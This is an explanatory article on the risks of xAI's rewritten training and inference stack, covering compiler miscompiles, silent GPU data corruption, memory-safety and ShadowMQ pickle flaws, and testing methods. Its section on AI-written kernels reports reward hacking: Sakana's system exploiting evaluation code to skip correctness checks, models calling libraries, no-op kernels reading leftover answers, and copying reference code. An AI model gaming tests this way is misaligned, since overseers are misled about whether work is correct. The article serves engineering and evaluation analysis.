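Users complained again in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that this time Anthropic could immediately rule out its inference software, and that it traced the problem to three changes in products such as Claude Code. xAI will also need to be able to rule out its software and find the source of a problem, because if users find Grok 4.8 disappointing, the reason could be its training data, the product around it or the new stack.

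### Bugs in Nvidia's compiler

The XLA bug shows that mature tools fail too, so replacing them isn't obviously riskier than keeping them. But xAI still can't avoid relying on an outside compiler, because any stack for Nvidia GPUs depends on ptxas, the Nvidia program that turns low-level GPU code into machine code.

In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), Justin Lebar, who had worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, describes testing ptxas by generating random programs and checking whether each still did the same thing after compilation. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and about a week later he had around 80, though some probably shared a cause. Many of the instruction sequences looked quite normal.

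Lebar also tested AMD's compiler and found bugs at about the same rate. AMD's is open source, so users can apply fixes at once or write their own, whereas they have to wait for Nvidia to fix ptxas. JAX and SGLang also use ptxas, so the rewrite probably hasn't changed this risk much, except that xAI's new kernels may contain instruction sequences that nobody has compiled before.

### Chips that return wrong results

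A GPU can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, even when the software is correct. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025) estimates that about one device in a thousand has such a fault. At that rate, a cluster of 220,000 GPUs would contain about 220 faulty ones.

ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents, caused by 13 GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training jobs. Only three led to a visible failure. In the Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues describe, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

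At ByteDance's rate, 220,000 GPUs running continuously would have between two and three incidents a day. The rate would probably fall over time, as it did at ByteDance, where 13 of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, before engineers had removed the worst GPUs. GB300s may be more or less reliable than ByteDance's chips.

Testing chips before deployment misses many faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults had shown up in tests before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared around a year later. Standard tests miss more than 60 per cent of faulty GPUs, because many faults occur only with certain operations and numbers. One faulty GPU multiplied matrices correctly in 16 bits but not in 32.

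Training programs usually have an alarm for infinite or undefined numbers, but it catches few errors. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated defects in a data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Of about 600 million wrong results, 1 per cent were infinite or undefined, 51 per cent were zeros and 48 per cent looked like ordinary numbers.

Faulty chips are especially troublesome for a company with new software, because the symptoms look like bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, at different steps. In another case, a GPU miscounted the tokens for a model's experts, and the program later stopped with an array-size error at a point where the code was correct. ByteDance's engineers have sometimes spent weeks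 looking for a software bug before they suspected the hardware. Engineers at xAI would be even more likely to blame the code, because their software is new.

One way to catch these errors is a checksum. Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, $A$ and $B$. Adding up each row of the result should give the same numbers as multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$:

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If $A$ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and $B$ has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of $B$ are 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by them also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU returned 51 instead of 50, the second sum would be 94 and the check would fail. For large matrices, the check takes well under a thousandth of the arithmetic of the full product.

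Ordinary rounding also makes the two sums differ slightly. Lei and colleagues found that an error had to be about 10,000 times as large for a 16-bit checksum to catch it as for a 32-bit one, so their system, AEGIS, uses 32 bits. When a result looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is idle between pipeline steps. The training software already discards and recomputes some intermediate results, and AEGIS also compares the two versions of these, which found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by 0.86 per cent.

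xAI could build something similar into its own stack without having to persuade a compiler to leave the extra calculations alone. A stack that relies heavily on pipelines should also have some idle time for repeating calculations.

### Memory errors, races and security flaws

AEGIS once raised an alarm about what turned out to be a software bug. The training program had read invalid data, and a kernel had then written past the end of its array. C and C++ make this kind of mistake easy. Here is a short example:

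```c
float scores[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    scores[i] = 0;
```

The array has room for four numbers, but the loop writes five because its condition uses `<=` instead of `<`. Python would stop with an error at the fifth. A C program usually keeps running and writes a zero over whatever comes next in memory. It may crash an hour later in a different part of the code, or it may keep running with a wrong number.

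Races, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, can be harder to find. Suppose xAI's engine gives a block of KV cache to a new request while the GPU is still reading it for an old one. Usually the GPU finishes reading before the new request overwrites the block. When it doesn't, one user's answer depends on another user's text, and the fault may disappear when an engineer adds code to look for it. A compiler can also introduce a race into correct code. Lebar reports that LLVM, a widely used compiler, sometimes split in two a write that had to happen all at once. He thought the split would be harmless 99 per cent of the time.

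Security agencies have warned about memory errors for years because attackers can use them to take over a program. In December 2023, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, together with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Python. C and C++ are the main languages the agencies want companies to move away from.

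The scheduler, the cache manager and the code that receives requests over the network all run on the CPU, and xAI could have written them in Rust, which it already used in 2023. The usual reply is that engineers write GPU kernels in C++ whatever language surrounds them. This is true of both SGLang's kernels and xAI's, but it doesn't explain the choice of C and C++ for the CPU code. The SpaceX engineers' experience with C++ is a reasonable argument for using it, though it concerns the staff rather than the language itself.

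Memory-safe languages don't prevent every security flaw, and the best-known flaws in inference engines involved Python. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described critical flaws in software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. The engines sent messages between their parts with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and decoded some of them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Loading a pickle can run any command its author put in it, so anyone who could send a message to the right network port could take control of the server.

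The Hacker News (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's Llama framework. Developers had copied the flawed code from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

A C engine has no reason to use pickle, so xAI has probably got rid of this flaw. But the engine needs its own code to decode messages, and in C a decoder that doesn't check a message's stated length can read or overwrite other memory. Keeping the source code private prevents attackers from studying it, but also excludes researchers like Oligo Security's, who report the flaws they find. If xAI copies open-source kernels or network code into its stack, it may also copy their flaws and then miss the public fixes.

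### Kernels written by AI

AI tools can write kernels much faster than people can, but they are also good at finding ways to pass a test without doing the work. The best-known case came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make PyTorch code run 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users could not reproduce the gains, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

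Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it skip the check for correct results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement. The system was searching for code with a high score, and the exploit produced a high score, so the system cheated without anyone telling it to.

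Similar tricks are common enough that *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists them. Some models write a kernel but never call it, and use a library instead. Others write a kernel that does nothing, which can pass if its output is assigned the memory that still holds the correct answer the test just calculated. *Kevin* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, and had to add strict rules because the model would copy the reference code instead of writing a kernel.

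Accidental bugs can pass tests too. Wafer, a start-up, describes an AI-written kernel that used more of the GPU's on-chip memory than it was allowed, and read whatever lay beyond the limit. Most tests accept small differences from the correct answer to allow for rounding, so they can miss this kind of fault. Wafer caught it by running the kernel repeatedly and requiring identical results.

By 2026, AI models had become much better at low-level work. In January, Lebar spent weeks building a test program for LLVM with an AI and found five bugs. In May, AI models wrote the program that found the ptxas bugs, and he did not read any of its code. He then had groups of 50 AI agents read LLVM's source code. They reported a possible bug every four minutes in one part of it and almost two a minute in another, though some of the reports were wrong. A few hours of this cost more than $10,000, which is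 very little for a company with xAI's computing budget, so AI may make the new stack safer on balance.

If xAI wrote the stack with Grok Build, as SemiAnalysis suggested, the main danger is that the same model writes both the kernel and the test. Grok 4.6's training tasks included kernel optimisation, and a model that learned to trick the scoring program during training might do the same in real work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures this behaviour by also running the agents' code on tasks that the agents can't see. xAI could use hidden tests for its kernels too.

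### Time and people

The most visible risk is delay, and Musk has already given the rewrite as one reason for Grok 4.8's slow development. Delay also creates pressure to skip the tests that would find silent errors, which can take a long time to track down later. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if a GPU's fault shows in only 0.01 per cent of training steps, finding it just by repeating the work would take the computing power of nearly three full training runs.

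When Anthropic found the XLA bug, it could ask Google's compiler engineers for help. If xAI finds a bug in its own scheduler, it can ask only the people who wrote that code. The problem is worse if AI wrote the code and nobody has read it closely, though an AI model can also explain unfamiliar code to a new engineer.

### Which checks catch what

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine types and concludes that no single test can catch them all. For wrong gradients, it suggests a numerical check, like the one described earlier for layer normalisation. To test a whole model, the engineer moves all the weights $\theta$ a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $v$, then the same distance the other way, and compares the change in the loss $L$ with what the backward pass predicts:

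$$\frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon v) - L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon} \approx v \cdot \nabla L(\theta)$$

This needs only two forward passes, whereas testing each of Grok 4.8's 2.5 trillion weights separately would take trillions. If the two sides differ, the engineer can repeat the test one layer at a time to find the mistake. The test has to use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, because BF16 would round away such small changes. It also checks only that the backward pass matches the forward pass, so it could miss a wrong mask in the forward pass, like Megatron's.

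Comparing the new code with a slow but trusted version, as Karpathy did for llm.c, can catch that kind of error. TTrace gives both versions the same weights and data, runs a single training step, and compares the results of every part of the model. It first estimates how much difference rounding alone can make by running the trusted version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. If the new code differs from the trusted version by much more than that, the cause is probably a bug. TTrace then feeds identical inputs to each part separately, so that an error in the first layer doesn't make all the later ones look wrong.

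TTrace works with PyTorch, so xAI would need a similar tool of its own to compare the new stack with its JAX code. TTrace checks against a trusted version that runs on a single GPU, which limits the test to small models. It can miss bugs that appear only with thousands of GPUs.

Matched loss curves are easier to produce but weaker evidence, because a new stack could match the old one's loss and still contain a serious error. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10 per cent, the loss at first stayed within 5 per cent of the normal run's, and the difference later became even harder to see.

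Repeating a run and checking that the results are identical, as Meta does to find faulty machines, can also expose race conditions, but not a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong answer every time. ByteDance's engineers made their training fully repeatable with almost no loss of speed, which cut their debugging time by 70 per cent.

For inference, xAI could run the old and new engines side by side on the same requests. Comparing their test scores would be a slow way to find bugs. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and a bug lowers its score by one percentage point, each engine would have to answer about 12,800 questions before the drop stood out clearly from chance. Comparing the probabilities they give each token is much more sensitive. Rounding will keep the probabilities from matching exactly, but a dropped token would be obvious.

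The choice of test questions also matters. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests Moonshot AI uses to check whether other companies run its Kimi models correctly. The tests include competition maths problems because their long answers reveal KV cache bugs and loss of accuracy from low-precision number formats that short tests miss. A separate test checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format.

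Comparing the new software with SGLang would be easiest on Grok 4.7, which xAI probably already runs on SGLang. Doing the same with Grok 4.8 would require writing an SGLang version of it, which the rewrite was supposed to make unnecessary.

A staged release limits the damage from whatever the other checks miss. It works only if engineers can connect complaints with recent changes, which Anthropic couldn't do quickly in 2025. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

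A staged release is the only one of these checks that xAI is known to have used, and Musk didn't mention testing the new engine when he announced the limited rollout of Grok 4.8. The rising evaluation scores he reported make a large error in the training code unlikely, but they are little evidence against a small one. xAI's engineers have very probably compared the new code with JAX and SGLang, since they had both, but the company hasn't said how.
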